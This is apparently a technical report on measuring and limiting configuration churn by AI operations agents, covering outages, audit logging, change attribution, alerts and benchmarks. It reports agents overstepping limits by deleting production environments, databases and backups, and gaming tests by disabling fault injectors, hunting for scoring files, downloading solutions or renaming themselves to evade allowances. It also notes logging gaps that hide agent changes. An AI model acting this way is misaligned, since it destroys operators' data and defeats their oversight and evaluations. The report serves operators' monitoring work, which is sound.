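Google's engineers had made almost the same mistake years earlier with ordinary automation. According to *Emergency Response*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering*, they were testing the software that shuts down old server installations, and submitted two requests for the same one. The first shutdown failed. When the software ran again, it looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty result, which it passed to the machine database as a filter. The database treated the empty filter as meaning all machines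 in such small installations around the world, and sent them to have their disks erased.

*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) gives a shorter account of what appears to be the same incident. An engineer meant to erase one rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which stores data close to users, but a faulty query selected every machine in the network.

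The incidents began the same way but differed in how much people could recover. Google moved its traffic to larger installations within an hour, so service slowed but stayed available. Most of the erased capacity returned within three days, and the rest took up to two months. Operators can rebuild an erased server if another copy of its data exists, but a training job with no saved progress has to start again.

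A selection error appears in the change log as a burst in which one account applies the same action to many targets. Each target appears only once, so gross and net change are equal. A legitimate clean-up can look similar, and the number of deletions alone may not distinguish the two, but the proportion deleted is more informative. Deleting 20 of 200 workloads could easily be routine, but deleting all 200 almost certainly isn't.

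### Replacement instead of repair

Deleting a component and creating a new one can fix a fault that nobody has diagnosed. Kubernetes, the cluster software described earlier, does this whenever it replaces a crashed copy of a service. This is safe because other copies keep serving customers and the crashed one holds no data that matters. It becomes dangerous when an agent finds a fault in a larger component, can't find a narrow repair, decides that starting over would be simpler, and has permission to delete. Everything that depends on the deleted components then stops working until the agent or its operator rebuilds them, and any data they held may be gone.

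In the best-known case, which is disputed, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS's coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem. Employees also told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools.

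Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon said that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

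These accounts conflict over the scale of the event and what to blame, but both could be right about the sequence. An agent may have chosen to replace the environment, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything. The company is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but outsiders can't judge whether a person would have chosen to unless they know what fault Kiro was trying to fix. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague to review access to production, which suggests that it considered the old permissions too loose for people as well as for agents.

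A less disputed case followed on 26 February 2026. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how the AI coding agent Claude Code wiped the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure to match a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the agent received the file listing what Terraform manages, then ran a "destroy" operation so it could set everything up correctly. The file covered more than the agent needed to rebuild. The operation deleted the network, the load balancers, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots meant as backups. AWS support helped restore the data in about a day. Grigorev accepts much of the blame,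 saying he relied too heavily on the agent.

Conventional automation has also replaced things it should have left alone. Another chapter of the same book describes a Google storage cluster holding several petabytes, where engineers had left each machine's first disk unused to improve speed. A year later, an automated process took the empty disk to mean that a machine had no storage configured, and wiped the machines to set them up from scratch. Google still had live copies of the data elsewhere.

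An agent makes more changes when it replaces an environment instead of repairing it. Repairing one setting takes one change, while deleting and recreating an environment with 40 components takes 80. The log contains a block of deletions and then a block of creations, often with the same names but new internal identifiers. If the agent restores every setting, the net change in configuration is zero, even though the database may now be empty. An operator who compares only the settings before and after could miss the data loss.

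### Repeated failed repair

When an alarm prompts an automated repair and the repair fails, the alarm stays on and prompts another attempt. Without a rule for when to stop, the attempts can continue indefinitely. They may also make the problem worse, for example by adding load to a system already under strain.

AWS had this problem during its October outage. The program that manages the physical machines behind AWS's virtual servers holds a lease on each machine, a claim that expires unless the program renews it every few minutes. It can't launch new virtual servers on a machine without a valid lease. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down, and when the database returned at 2:25, the program tried to renew them all. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and the program put them back in the queue.

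A simplified example shows how a program can work at full speed and achieve nothing. Suppose it has the capacity to renew 500 leases a minute, and an attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 2,000 leases at once, it finishes them all in four minutes. If it works on 10,000 at once, sharing its capacity equally, each needs 20 minutes, so every attempt expires and the program starts again. Renewal succeeds only if

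leases in progress ≤ capacity per minute × minutes before expiry

which in this example means no more than 2,500 at a time. At 4:14, AWS engineers reduced the incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear the queues. By 5:28, the program had renewed every lease. AWS had no established procedure for this kind of recovery, so the engineers had to proceed carefully.

Some older automation stops itself. Google once paired tests of new clusters with scripts that fixed whatever the tests found wrong. If a fix failed several times, the software stopped and notified a person. The fixes were meant to be idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. This would have let teams safely run them every 15 minutes, but some fixes were not idempotent. The tests also became unreliable, and a false failure followed by an unnecessary fix could leave a cluster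 in an inconsistent state.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents should handle alarms first and call a person only when they are stuck. The agents would need permission to act without approval. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects them to succeed in many cases, but predicts that they will eventually meet an incident too complex for them, try to repair it, and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to work against agents that are still making failing repairs.

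This is a forecast, and Hochstein's evidence for it is indirect. Hochstein argues that a control system must be complex to handle a wide range of situations, but that this complexity makes its behavior harder to predict. Hochstein also cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work. The incident supports the claim that agents act in ways people don't expect, but it is weak evidence of how often they would persist with a bad repair. Google's experience supports another part of the scenario. Google warns that when automation takes over daily operations, people lose the practice they need to run the system themselves when the automation fails.

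The conditions for such an incident already exist. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that carry out repairs autonomously, and Microsoft's agent can do so too. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of an incident that clearly fits the forecast. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since few companies have let agents make repairs autonomously for long, and many never publish details of their failures.

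In the closest recent case, AI increased the demand for changes, but people made them all. In November 2026, outages hit an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency and several large banks. Forlini reports in *A failure of implementation* (2026) that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly applied software patches. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own employees with the patching. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test each update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws.

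Repeated repairs are easy to recognize in a log when the automation always responds the same way, because the same alarm precedes the same action on the same target. A language model may instead try different repairs, such as restarting a checkout service, then giving it more memory, then redirecting its traffic, with a different explanation each time. These entries look unrelated until an operator groups them by incident and checks whether the alarm cleared after any of them. If people and the agent have begun undoing each other's changes, the log will contain entries from two accounts changing the same setting to opposite values.

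### What language-model agents add

Conventional software has produced all of these patterns, so operators can't avoid them by not using AI. Language-model agents mainly change how far a mistake can spread and how easily people can anticipate it.

The first difference is that an agent can take a wider range of actions. AWS's health checker could do a lot of harm, but only by taking equipment in and out of service. An agent with an engineer's access token can do anything the engineer can. Google's disk-erasing software also had dangerous powers, but its designers had chosen them for a particular job and could have added a check for empty filters at the one point where it mattered. An agent may assemble a new procedure each time it runs, so the same check can be missing from a command that nobody has reviewed.

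Agents can also take a long time between reading a system's state and changing it. A control loop may act within seconds of a measurement, while the Kiro triage agent described earlier took more than 13 minutes to reach a diagnosis. If an agent that slow were allowed to make repairs, it would often act on outdated information, particularly if other agents were responding to the same alarm.

Agents can also take far too many actions while giving a sensible reason for each one. Malhotra describes an agent that opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. One morning it opened many more than usual. Each was reasonable by itself, but dozens of the jobs had failed with the same error because of a single infrastructure fault. Opening an investigation doesn't change production, but an agent with permission to repair each job separately could have made dozens of changes in response to that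 one fault.

The team corrected this agent by adding an instruction to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations. When the pattern returned, the agent grouped the failures and opened fewer investigations. This is an advantage over conventional automation, which someone would have had to reprogram. But Malhotra estimates that such an instruction works about 80% of the time. At that rate, if each occasion is independent, an agent that meets the same situation ten times has about an 89% chance of ignoring the instruction at least once.

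Borrowed access also makes an agent harder to stop. In the AWS and Google incidents, engineers limited the damage by switching off the automation, which had its own controls. If an agent acts through an engineer's token, its changes may appear under the engineer's name in the change log, and revoking the token could lock that engineer out during the incident.

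## Counting changes and computing churn

To measure churn, an operator has to decide what counts as one change, which records to count from and how to attribute each change. Each decision can alter the total by a factor of ten or more. The operator should report these choices with the result, because "nine changes a day" could mean nine restarts or nine releases that each altered fifty settings.

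### What counts as one change

Suppose the lamp shop runs 30 copies of its checkout service during a sale, and an agent performs a rolling restart, which replaces the copies a few at a time so that the service stays available. *Rollout Restart Kubernetes Deployment from Java using YAKC* quotes source code showing that the Kubernetes restart command writes the current time into the service's template, the description from which Kubernetes makes each copy. Control loops, not the command, then replace the 30 copies because they no longer match the template. An agent could get a similar result by deleting the copies one at a time and letting Kubernetes recreate them.

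| Unit | Rolling restart of 30 copies | Deleting 30 copies one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Write calls by the agent | 1 | 30 |
| Write calls by the agent and the control loops | At least 61 | At least 60 |
| Copies replaced | 30 | 30 |
| Fields altered | 1 (the timestamp) | 0 |
| Deployments | 1, with no new software | 0 |

Counting write calls measures how often the agent acted, and counting the copies replaced measures how much of the system it disturbed. Fields (individual settings) are the right unit for comparing gross change with net change. Counting deployments allows a comparison with DORA's surveys but leaves out most of what an infrastructure agent does.

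For most purposes, the best main unit is the executed write call, stored with a list of the resources and fields it altered. The list lets an operator compute the other units later, which a count of calls alone doesn't allow because one call can make many changes. An example in Kubernetes' documentation replaces one field and removes another in a single request, and a request can also delete every object that matches a filter.

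Eight restarts leave a new restart timestamp in the template, so an automatic comparison would show a net change of one field even though every real setting is the same. The operator should leave such timestamps out of the comparison and count restarts separately. The operator should also leave out writes that set a field to the value it already had, because they don't alter the system.

### Which records to count from

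Requests to change a Kubernetes cluster go through the API server, which can keep an audit log. This log is the most complete record of an agent's changes to a cluster, but according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server logs nothing until someone supplies a policy file. The policy also sets the level of detail. At the "Metadata" level, the log contains the user, the time, the target and the verb, such as "patch" or "delete", but not the content of the request. That is enough to count calls. To find out which fields the calls altered, the operator needs at least the "Request" level for resources the agent may change, along with a copy of the starting configuration.

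Counting lines in this log would overcount requests, because one request can produce several events as it passes through different stages. In the documentation's example, 100 requests a second produce about 200 events. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* lists fields for each request's unique audit ID, verb and response status. The operator can count unique IDs instead of lines, keep only the verbs that write, and use the response status to separate executed writes from rejected ones.

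The log can also be incomplete when churn is highest. If Kubernetes sends the events to another system, it first puts them in a buffer, which holds 10,000 events by default, and drops any that don't fit. An agent stuck in a fast loop could overflow the buffer and appear less active than it was.

The objects in a cluster are a poor substitute for an audit log. DevToCash's *Build a 'What Changed?' Agent* (2026), a blog's guide to finding the changes that preceded an alarm, points out that Kubernetes keeps no general modification time for an object, only the last time each tool changed it. Ten edits with the same tool therefore look like one. The guide dates releases by their ReplicaSets, the objects that manage all copies made from one version of a template. This works for finding a recent release but not for counting flaps. When a service returns to an earlier version, Kubernetes reuses the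 old ReplicaSet, so a service that switches between two versions twenty times still has only two ReplicaSets.

The main record on AWS is CloudTrail, which logs calls to AWS services. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that every account automatically has the past 90 days of "management events" in each region. These are operations on resources, such as creating a network. "Data events" are operations inside a resource, such as altering a record in a database table, and AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* says that CloudTrail doesn't log them by default. Events appear in no particular order, so an operator must sort them by time before working out which write replaced which. At least one service, Greengrass, doesn't log refused requests, so a count of zero rejections there doesn't show that none occurred.

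CloudTrail's default settings can hide an agent's changes. Many agents reach AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools. According to AWS's guidance on agent access, when AWS runs the server, CloudTrail classifies the calls forwarded by the server as data events. The default settings don't log data events, so an operator who keeps the defaults would record engineers' direct changes but miss the agent's. Logging data events fixes this but makes double counting possible, because AWS also logs each call to a tool on its general MCP server separately. One change may then appear both as a tool call and as the operation it caused.

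For long-term records, a customer sets up a "trail" that copies events to storage. Anyone with the right permission can stop or delete a trail, although AWS still keeps the last 90 days of activity visible. An agent should not have that permission if the operator wants to count its changes.

Version-control history shows who edited the recorded configuration, who approved the edit and what the old value was. It omits restarts, manual changes and everything control loops do. An edit may reach production hours after approval, or never. Some teams combine several edits into one when they accept them, which lowers the count.

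Terraform, the tool from the DataTalks.Club incident, can export its plans in a machine-readable format. According to the *JSON Output Format Overview* from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, a plan has an entry for every resource instance in the configuration, including those that won't change. The operator should count only the entries that create, update or delete something, because counting all of them would measure the size of the system. Some entries also include a reason for the change, such as that Terraform must replace a resource because it can't update it in place. This helps to explain why an agent replaced something instead of repairing it.

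However, a plan only proposes changes, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter its final effect. An operator should therefore count only applied plans and check what they did. Plans also list drift that Terraform has found since it last saved the system's state, but not the number of writes that caused it. Terraform can't detect drift in resources it doesn't manage, according to HashiCorp's *detecting and managing drift with terraform*.

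Snapshots are a simpler option. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends copying the configuration of each environment on a schedule and comparing the copies, mainly to find differences between test and production systems. Comparing successive snapshots of production shows its net change, but misses every value the agent set and then replaced between snapshots. These intermediate changes are often most of the churn.

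Most operators will need to combine several of these records. DevToCash's guide converts six sources into entries with the same parts, including the time, the source, what the change affected and who made it. If a source doesn't name anyone, the guide enters "unknown". To compute churn, each entry also needs the field, its old and new values, and whether the write succeeded. One Terraform run may appear in the version-control history, Terraform's own output and CloudTrail, so the operator should count it only in the record closest to production and use the others to explain it.

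### Deciding whose change it was

When an agent uses an engineer's access token, asking it to add its own name to each request doesn't reliably separate its changes from the engineer's, because it could omit the name or use a different one. Malhotra gives the example of an agent that uses up the allowance for "Sachin" and continues as "Sachin two". In a churn report, an agent that switched names halfway through 34 changes would appear as two agents with 17 changes each.

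Malhotra's solution is to run a proxy beside each agent session and route all of the agent's outgoing requests through it. The proxy holds the real credentials and stamps every request with the agent's identity and, optionally, a session number. If the agent starts a job in the cluster, the cluster copies the stamp onto the job as a label, and any jobs it starts inherit the label. If a script started this way makes 500 edits one hour after the agent has finished, those edits still count as the agent's work. This arrangement fails if the agent can edit the labels or has another route to the cluster.

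Kubernetes already has a mechanism for such a proxy. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that a program can log in as itself and add request headers that name the user it is acting for, with extra fields that could hold a session number. The API server checks that the program is allowed to do this, applies the named user's permissions, and records both identities in the audit log. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a working proxy that sets these headers from the information it has about each caller on a private network.

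Other names in the records are less reliable. Kubernetes' documentation warns that the client supplies the "user agent" field, which "must not be trusted". The caller can also set the name that Kubernetes uses to track who owns a field, using an option described in Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout restart* documentation.

The MCP servers that AWS manages add two marks to the calls they pass on. According to AWS, one shows that the call came through such a server and the other names the server. The agent can't forge these marks because AWS adds them itself. A company that runs its own MCP server has to program it to add tags, which are only as trustworthy as the server's code. Both methods have a large gap, which AWS acknowledges, because an agent with shell access can call AWS directly and those calls are unmarked. An operator who assumes that all unmarked changes were made by humans will therefore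 underestimate the agent's churn.

AWS's source identity feature also covers direct calls. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the source identity is a value that is set when a session begins, can't be changed during the session, and persists if the session switches to another role. AWS doesn't check that the value is true, so a trusted proxy should set it. CloudTrail omits the value when an AWS service acts on the user's behalf.

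Other automation often responds to an agent's changes. If an agent raises the number of checkout copies from four to six, a control loop creates two copies under its own identity. These are induced changes, which would not have happened without the agent's write. The operator should report them separately from the agent's direct changes. Adding the two kinds together would give the rolling restart a score of 61, but leaving out the induced changes would hide that the restart replaced every copy.

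An induced change is easy to trace when the records link it to its cause. Kubernetes usually records which object owns another, so an operator can trace a new copy back through its ReplicaSet to the service whose template changed. Where no link exists, the operator can treat automated changes to the same resource within a few minutes as induced. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues similarly grouped changes made within five minutes of each other. Lengthening the window catches slower reactions but also includes more unrelated changes.

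Sometimes two processes repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same setting. For example, an agent may keep setting the number of copies of a service to six while an autoscaler, a control loop that adjusts that number to suit the traffic, keeps returning it to four. Each makes half of the changes, but neither would have made so many alone. The operator should count all of the changes and label them as a conflict, because assigning them all to one side would hide the cause.

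An agent that only proposes changes appears to cause no churn, because its changes are executed under the names of the people who accept them. Each entry should therefore record both who proposed the change and who executed it.

### One day's log

Suppose an agent manages the lamp shop's checkout service for a day and attempts 40 writes, each to a single field. The system rejects six and executes the other 34, which alter 12 different fields across three resources: the service, its load balancer and a file of shared settings. Nobody else changes these fields that day.

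| Setting | Executed writes | Writes replaced by a later one | Value at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 8 | 7 | Same as at the start |
| Memory limit | 5 | 4 | New |
| Request timeout | 5 | 4 | Same as at the start |
| Retry limit | 4 | 3 | New |
| Four settings, each changed and changed back | 8 | 4 | Same as at the start |
| Four settings, each changed once | 4 | 0 | New |
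| **Total** | **34** | **22** | **6 of 12 fields are new** |

The last write to each field is still in effect at midnight, so 34 − 12 = 22 writes were overwritten. Six fields end the day with a new value, and the other six end with their original value. Suppose also that the agent resolved four incidents. The main measures of churn are then as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
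| Changes per hour | executed writes ÷ hours | 34 ÷ 24 = 1.4 |
| Resources touched | number of different resources with at least one executed write | 3 |
| Gross-to-net ratio | executed writes ÷ fields with a new value at the end | 34 ÷ 6 = 5.7 |
| Share overwritten | executed writes replaced by a later write ÷ executed writes | 22 ÷ 34 = 65% |
| Survival time of a setting | time of the next write to the field − time of this write | Median of 90 minutes for the request timeout |
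| Share of attempts rejected | rejected writes ÷ attempted writes | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |
| Changes per resolved incident | executed writes ÷ incidents resolved | 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 |

The agent made 34 writes, but six would have been enough to reach the same final configuration. The other 28 may still have included useful changes, for example if the agent added copies for the lunchtime rush and removed them afterwards.

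Some settings are still in force when the measurement period ends, so their exact survival times are unknown. Suppose the agent wrote the request timeout at 9:00, 9:30, 11:00, 11:20 and 15:00, and the period ended at midnight. The first four values lasted 30, 90, 20 and 220 minutes. The fifth had already lasted 540 minutes by midnight, so it must be the longest of the five, and the median is 90 minutes. Dropping the fifth value would lower the median to 60 minutes and make the settings look less stable than they were.

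### How each measure can mislead

The hourly average hides bursts. The agent in Malhotra's clean-up incident deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, which averages out to only about eight changes an hour over a day. It is safer to also report the busiest hour and minute.

An agent can also lower its count of write calls by bundling several changes into each request. If it put its 34 field changes into five requests, the count would fall by 85%, but the configuration would change just as much. An agent with a target to make fewer changes might learn to do this, and a team that wants its agent to look good might do it too. The number of fields per request would rise from 1 to 6.8, so an operator who tracks both numbers would notice. Change budgets can deal with bundling by weighting each change by its size and risk.

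The number of resources touched is a rough guide to how widely an agent acts, but a poor measure of blast radius. A routing rule shared by every service counts as one resource, and so does the timer for an internal report. Operators could also list how many services depend on each resource.

The gross-to-net ratio depends on when the period begins and ends. If an agent doubles the number of copies every morning and halves it every evening, the net change is one field when the period ends at noon and zero when it ends at midnight. The ratio is undefined when the net change is zero, so the operator has to report the gross and net counts separately. A report that omitted undefined ratios would miss the worst cases of flapping. The ratio also can't distinguish flapping from an autoscaler that is working correctly.

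Cautious behavior can raise the overwritten share. Malhotra allows an agent to release a feature gradually to internal users, from 0% to 100%. If the agent does this in steps of 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, three of its four writes are overwritten, giving a share of 75%. An agent that went straight to 100% would have a share of zero. Operators can avoid penalizing the safer method by marking planned steps in advance and counting each sequence as one change when they compute the share. The individual steps should still count towards the hourly total.

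A long survival time may mean that a setting was right or that nobody has looked at it. Survival time is most informative when the operator knows who replaced the value. If people often undo an agent's settings within an hour, its judgment is probably poor. If the agent replaces its own settings, it may be experimenting on the production system.

Rejected attempts don't alter production, so they aren't churn. They are still worth recording because they show what an agent would have done with looser controls. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, a test of agents that look after a running system, include them in a measure of risk:

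risk = (changes outside the affected services + forbidden attempts) ÷ (executed changes + forbidden attempts)

Only some rejections are forbidden attempts. Suppose that in the lamp shop's log, four of the six rejections happened because another program had updated the same resource since the agent read it, and two because the agent lacked permission. If one executed write was also outside the affected services, the risk would be (1 + 2) ÷ (34 + 2), or about 8%. The four conflicts suggest stale plans, a separate problem that contributed to the AWS outage. Retries can also inflate the count, since an agent that retries one forbidden request six times has made only one mistake.

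Changes per resolved incident comes closest to measuring whether an agent's changes were worth making, but it depends on what counts as resolved. The agent that restarted a leaking checkout service eight times a day could close eight alarms with eight changes and score a perfect 1. If the operator treats the leak as one incident, the score is 8, though strictly the incident is still open. An incident should count as resolved only if it does not recur, and alarms with the same cause should count once. Tian and colleagues apply a similar rule, crediting a repair only if the symptom disappears and does not return before the test's own software removes the fault.

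An agent can also score well by choosing easy incidents or leaving difficult ones to people. The operator should report how many incidents the agent received, how many it resolved, and how many changes it made on those it didn't resolve. In one of Tian and colleagues' cases, an agent made two ineffective configuration changes and had a third attempt rejected before it found the right rollback. A report that counted only the rollback would omit the two ineffective changes.

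### What to compare the numbers with

The lamp shop's checkout service averaged nine changes a day before the agent arrived. The increase is the difference between that average and the new total, which includes the agent's 34 changes and any that engineers still make. The agent may have taken over work that engineers used to do. If engineers still make four changes a day to other checkout settings, the total has risen from 9 to 38, an increase of 29. If they make none, the increase is 25.

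Comparing with the period before the agent is easy, but other things change over time as well. The company may have introduced the agent just before a busy sale or along with a new version of the software. It may also have introduced the agent after a month with unusually many changes, when the number would have fallen anyway, which makes the agent look better than it is. If the company switched on detailed logging at the same time as the agent, the earlier count will be too low, which probably makes the agent look worse than it is. The nine must also be in the same unit as the 34. If the nine came from version-control history, it probably omits restarts and manual edits.

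An operator who kept no records before deploying an agent can still reconstruct part of that period. CloudTrail's event history holds 90 days of management events, so most of it would predate an agent deployed last month. Several weeks of data are better than a single day because the number of changes can vary greatly from day to day.

A matched service without an agent helps to separate the agent's effect from events that affect the whole company. The calculation, which statisticians call difference in differences, is

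effect = (agent's service after − before) − (matched service after − before)

If the shop's catalogue service went from 8 changes a day to 12 over the same period, the estimated effect on checkout is 29 − 4, or 25 extra changes a day. This assumes the two services would have followed the same trend without the agent, which is false if managers gave the agent to the service they expected to cause the most trouble. Close matches are also hard to find, as Gember-Jacobson and colleagues discovered with their networks.

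The agent may also affect the matched service. If its changes to checkout force engineers to adjust the catalogue, or if it frees them to make more improvements there, the catalogue's count rises and the estimate becomes too small. A company with many similar services can reduce the selection problem by randomly choosing which ones get the agent first, but the services can still affect each other.

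Tian and colleagues also ran each application without an agent, using the same configuration and schedule of faults. They compared the harm to users against this no-action run and found that some agents left users worse off than no action did. The same comparison works for churn. Control loops restart crashed copies and move traffic with or without an agent, so subtracting the changes in the no-action run leaves those the agent made or induced. A no-action run is only practical in a test system.

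This comparison counts every repair as extra churn, even a necessary one. Identifying the avoidable churn requires a second comparison, with the fewest changes that would fix each fault. The no-action run is also unrealistic because in a real company an engineer would eventually step in and make changes. In SRE-Marathon, each fault ends by itself after four to twelve minutes, which makes doing nothing look better than it would in production. Repeating the same faults doesn't reproduce the timing of everything else, so the operator should run each version several times.

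### Alerts on the total

Once an operator has a baseline, software can raise an alarm when the total goes far above it. This catches problems that reviewers would miss by checking changes one at a time, since each change may look acceptable on its own. Malhotra's team set such an alarm on the number of investigations opened each hour by the agent described earlier that investigated failed test jobs. One morning, a single infrastructure fault led the agent to open dozens of investigations, and the alarm alerted the engineer on duty.

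The threshold for such an alarm is a trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. If the checkout service's nine changes a day were independent and equally likely at any time, three or more would fall in the same clock hour about 58 times a year, and four or more about five times. A threshold of four would be reasonable under those assumptions. Real changes cluster, especially during incidents and office hours, so the operator should check the threshold against several weeks of the service's records.

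A high total does not always mean that the agent is at fault. If forty jobs fail for forty different reasons, forty investigations may be correct. A second measure can distinguish the two cases:

actions per distinct error = actions taken ÷ number of different error messages behind them

Forty investigations of the same error give a result of 40, while forty investigations of unrelated errors give 1. Grouping by error message is imperfect, since one fault can produce several messages and two faults can produce the same one. But the engineer could use it to decide where to look first.

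Operators should set alarms on each resource as well as on each agent. If ten agents each make three changes to the same load balancer, it changes 30 times, but every agent may stay below its own threshold. The engineer can then use the session numbers that the proxy adds to identify the sessions involved.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. Malhotra calls this kind of alarm a smoke detector rather than a lock, because it reports activity that has already happened. In the clean-up incident, an alarm on the hourly total would probably have come too late to save most of the workloads. Stopping changes at that speed requires a rate limit.

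## Testing an agent's churn before it may change production

An operator can find many excess changes before they reach production by running the agent on a test copy of the system, with artificial traffic and the same tools and permissions it would have in production. Four kinds of test expose different kinds of excess change.

| Test | What the operator sets up | Best response | What to record |
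|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | Normal traffic and brief, harmless disturbances, with no fault | Change nothing | Every change and the alert or measurement that prompted it |
| Single fault | One fault whose smallest repair the operator knows | Make that repair, clean up and stop | Whether the fault stays fixed, how many changes the agent made, and what it left behind |
| Overlapping faults | Several faults at once, arriving without notice | Repair the faults that hurt users most and leave healthy services alone | Changes that hit no live fault or repaired nothing, and harm to users compared with no action |
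| Vague instruction | A routine job that doesn't say exactly what to change | Ask, or investigate until only one reading fits | Whether the agent asked, and everything it changed besides the intended target |

The operator should hide the test machinery from the agent. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) warns that in two older benchmarks the agent can find and switch off the programs that cause the faults, which makes the symptoms disappear without a repair.

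### A healthy system

In the lamp shop's test copy, traffic might double at lunchtime while one instance of the catalogue service crashes and a control loop replaces it. The agent doesn't need to act on either event, so any change it makes is unnecessary.

Published tests rarely include cases where there is no fault to fix. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing agents that operate cloud systems, does include them. According to *When Infrastructure Learns to Fix Itself*, a summary of that work by the consultancy Develeap, some agents mistook normal activity for failures in these cases. The agents included one built on GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about current models. AIOpsLab scores fault detection separately from repair, so a false alarm counts as a wrong answer but doesn't show whether the agent would have changed anything.

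Clark and colleagues' SREGym, a set of 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters, includes software that could make the healthy test harder. It can add noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a restart of an unrelated program. In the noisy runs, it started two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure. In one problem, a service was missing a setting, but an agent noticed a low memory limit on a different service and raised that instead. The researchers always combined the noise with a real fault, but an operator could run the same disturbances alone and count the agent's changes.

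The healthy test needs to be long. Suppose a scheduler starts the agent every two minutes, or 720 times a day. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule given earlier, 60 independent starts without a change are still consistent with a 5% chance of an unnecessary change per start, or 36 a day. To be fairly confident that the agent makes no more than one a day, the operator needs about 2,160 starts without a change, which takes three days.

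### One fault at a time

Agents do best when they face a single incident and have plenty of time. In SREGym, an agent has up to 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then a repair. Software checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent designed for reliability work, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Without noise, the agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of failures, depending on the agent and its model.

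Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. Noise reduced that rate to 61.1%, while Claude Code with the same model stayed at about 76%. Stratus also did worse on 13 problems with failure types missing from the older benchmarks, such as disk errors. It repaired 59% of those 13 problems even without noise.

These rates don't show how many changes a repair took. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 still fixed 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, but it averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. Stratus can undo a failed attempt and try again. If each attempt and each undo were a single write, and Stratus undid all but the last attempt, it would make about 2.8 writes after a correct diagnosis and 6.6 after a wrong one, for the same net change. With the model Kimi K2.5, the number of attempts was almost the same either way, so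 operators should measure it for their own agent.

The test must also check that the fault is gone, because an agent can clear an alert without repairing anything. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, one of the older benchmarks, a program that only keeps restarting things can pass 8 of 18 repair problems. The leaking checkout service from earlier would pass such a test after every restart while still leaking.

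An agent can repair a system and still leave work unfinished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged storage system. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the system worked afterwards, 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart, and only 38.9% of the checks that they had cleaned up. The clean-up figure comes from two tasks, so it isn't a general rate, but every combination left something undone, such as an incident still marked as open or a scheduler limit at the wrong value.

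Cleaning up takes extra changes, so a test that rewards low churn could reward agents for skipping it. The operator should count clean-up as part of the smallest repair. Comparing the system's state before and after is also safer than counting only commands labeled as writes. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent opened a damaged database to inspect it before copying its log of recent writes. Opening the database first can destroy the data needed for recovery.

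A few agents chose drastic repairs. Gao and colleagues describe one that wiped a database node to make it rejoin its cluster after a network fault. Their reviewers, who used a language model to screen the logs, flagged only 27 of 16,511 commands as dangerous, though they may have missed some. In 22 of the 27, the agent was looking for the test's scoring files. One agent downloaded the published solution twice.

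### Overlapping faults

SRE-Marathon resembles a continuous shift more than a series of separate incidents. In each run, Tian and colleagues injected about sixty faults over an hour, then watched for another 30 minutes. New faults arrived four times as often by the end of the hour as at the start. About six were active at once on average, with a peak of 10 or 11. Some faults came from code changes that had passed their tests. The benchmark started the agent every 120 seconds and stopped it 110 seconds later. The agent received all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, but was not told when a fault began. The researchers deliberately made this schedule harsher than a typical hour in production.

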